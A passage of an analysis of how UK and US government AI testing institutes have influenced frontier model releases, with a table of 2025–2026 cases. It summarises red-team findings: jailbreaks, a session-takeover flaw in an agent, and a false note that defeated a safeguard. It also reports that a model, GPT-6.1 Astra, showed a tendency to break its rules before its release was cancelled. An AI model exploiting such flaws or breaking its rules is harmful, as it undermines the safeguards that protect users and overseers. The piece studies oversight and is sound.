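Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. This position is partly self-interested, since a company would rather argue its case before it loses customers. But a statutory process could also require officials to state which finding justified the decision, so outsiders could check whether a test supported it. Outsiders received no such explanation with the export order.

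### Influence that outsiders can't see

The public record may understate the effect of testing. Because AISI often leaves developers unnamed and American testing can be classified, a serious finding may reach the developer and a few officials without becoming public.

Delays are particularly easy to miss because developers seldom announce release dates far in advance. If a finding made OpenAI move a launch from 3 to 10 October, customers would see only the launch on 10 October. The public learned about the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper, and smaller changes of plan are less likely to make the news.

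Developers may also act before a test. A company that expects AISI to spend weeks attacking its classifiers has a reason to strengthen them first. AISI would then find less, and the test would appear to have had little effect even though the company had strengthened its classifiers because of it. American developers have had another reason to satisfy government testers since June, when Anthropic lost access to its customers for more than two weeks.

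Findings from earlier tests can also affect new models. OpenAI checks that each new model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. If these include AISI's 2025 jailbreaks, AISI's testing may still be affecting releases, even if OpenAI doesn't mention AISI.

These explanations are plausible, but we shouldn't give them too much weight, because hidden influence could explain any record, including one in which testing had no effect. If developers were preparing for AISI's tests, we would expect its experts to need more time to break the safeguards. They did need far more time with the newer of the two systems AISI compared in 2025. But developers have other reasons to stop jailbreaks, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, so we can't tell from this comparison how much AISI contributed.

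A company's internal records would be better evidence. A message postponing a launch "until AISI has finished" would be enough to show that government testing had changed a release decision, as would a draft release plan with a finding and a new date written next to it. An embedded evaluator could look for such records, and a regulator could ask for them.

### Why both sides might exaggerate

Developers and institutes both benefit from reports of successful cooperation. A developer can show customers that government experts have examined its product, and an institute can show ministers that its budget is well spent. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of this cooperation on the same day in 2025, and AISI welcomed them. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cited them as evidence of "concrete security improvements".

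The two companies also chose which findings to describe, and they had little reason to mention flaws they couldn't fix or recommendations they rejected. A list of fixes therefore doesn't show what share of the institutes' findings led to a change.

British ministers have made broader claims. In December 2025 Narayan said that the government was helping to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems "are widely used", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's work with OpenAI on biological safeguards supports his claim, since it began two months before the first launch. But Anthropic's account includes flaws that testers found only after deployment.

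DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also highlighted a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time it took to find a universal jailbreak. To estimate AISI's share of that improvement, we would need to know how much safeguards improved at a similar developer that AISI didn't test, and how much work the tested developer did on its own.

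The companies' self-interest gives less reason to doubt their accounts of individual repairs. OpenAI had to admit that an attacker could have taken over its customers' sessions, and Anthropic had to admit that a false note could defeat an early safeguard. Companies don't usually invent such faults to please a government. Their descriptions are also specific enough to show how a finding led to a change.

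There is no comparable admission about delays or cancellations. We can therefore be fairly confident that government testing has led to repairs, but can conclude very little about whether it has had any stronger effect. This may be partly because of when and how the testers work. AISI had months to help OpenAI improve its biological safeguards, and a jailbreak is a specific fault that engineers can try to fix. AISI tested Astra days before launch and found a tendency to break the rules, which OpenAI could probably have reduced only with more training, tighter monitoring or narrower access. A finding like that is more likely to change a release if it comes while the developer is still training the model.

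### The cases compared

The last column rates the evidence that government testing caused the effect.

| Case | Effect | Did the finding come first? | Does the developer credit it? | Had its own tests already led there? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Repair, apparently after release | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Strong |
| AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Repairs before and around two launches | Yes | Yes | Unclear for individual flaws | Fairly strong |
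| AISI, CAISI and Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Repairs and a restructured safeguard | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Fairly strong, though the timing relative to launches is unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Narrower access to hacking features | Before release, but perhaps not before the decision | No | Yes | Weak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled release | Only a finding about the previous model | No, according to press reports | Yes, reportedly | Very weak |
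| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None visible from AISI, which had no access before release | No AISI finding | Not applicable | Not applicable | None for AISI, unknown for American testers |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | None visible | Unclear whether AISI tested them before release | No known credit | Unknown | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | None visible | Unclear | No known credit | Unknown | None |
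| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Access cut off for 18 days by government order | Officials apparently knew of flaws, but the source is unclear | Anthropic cites the order | No | Strong for the order, weak for testing |
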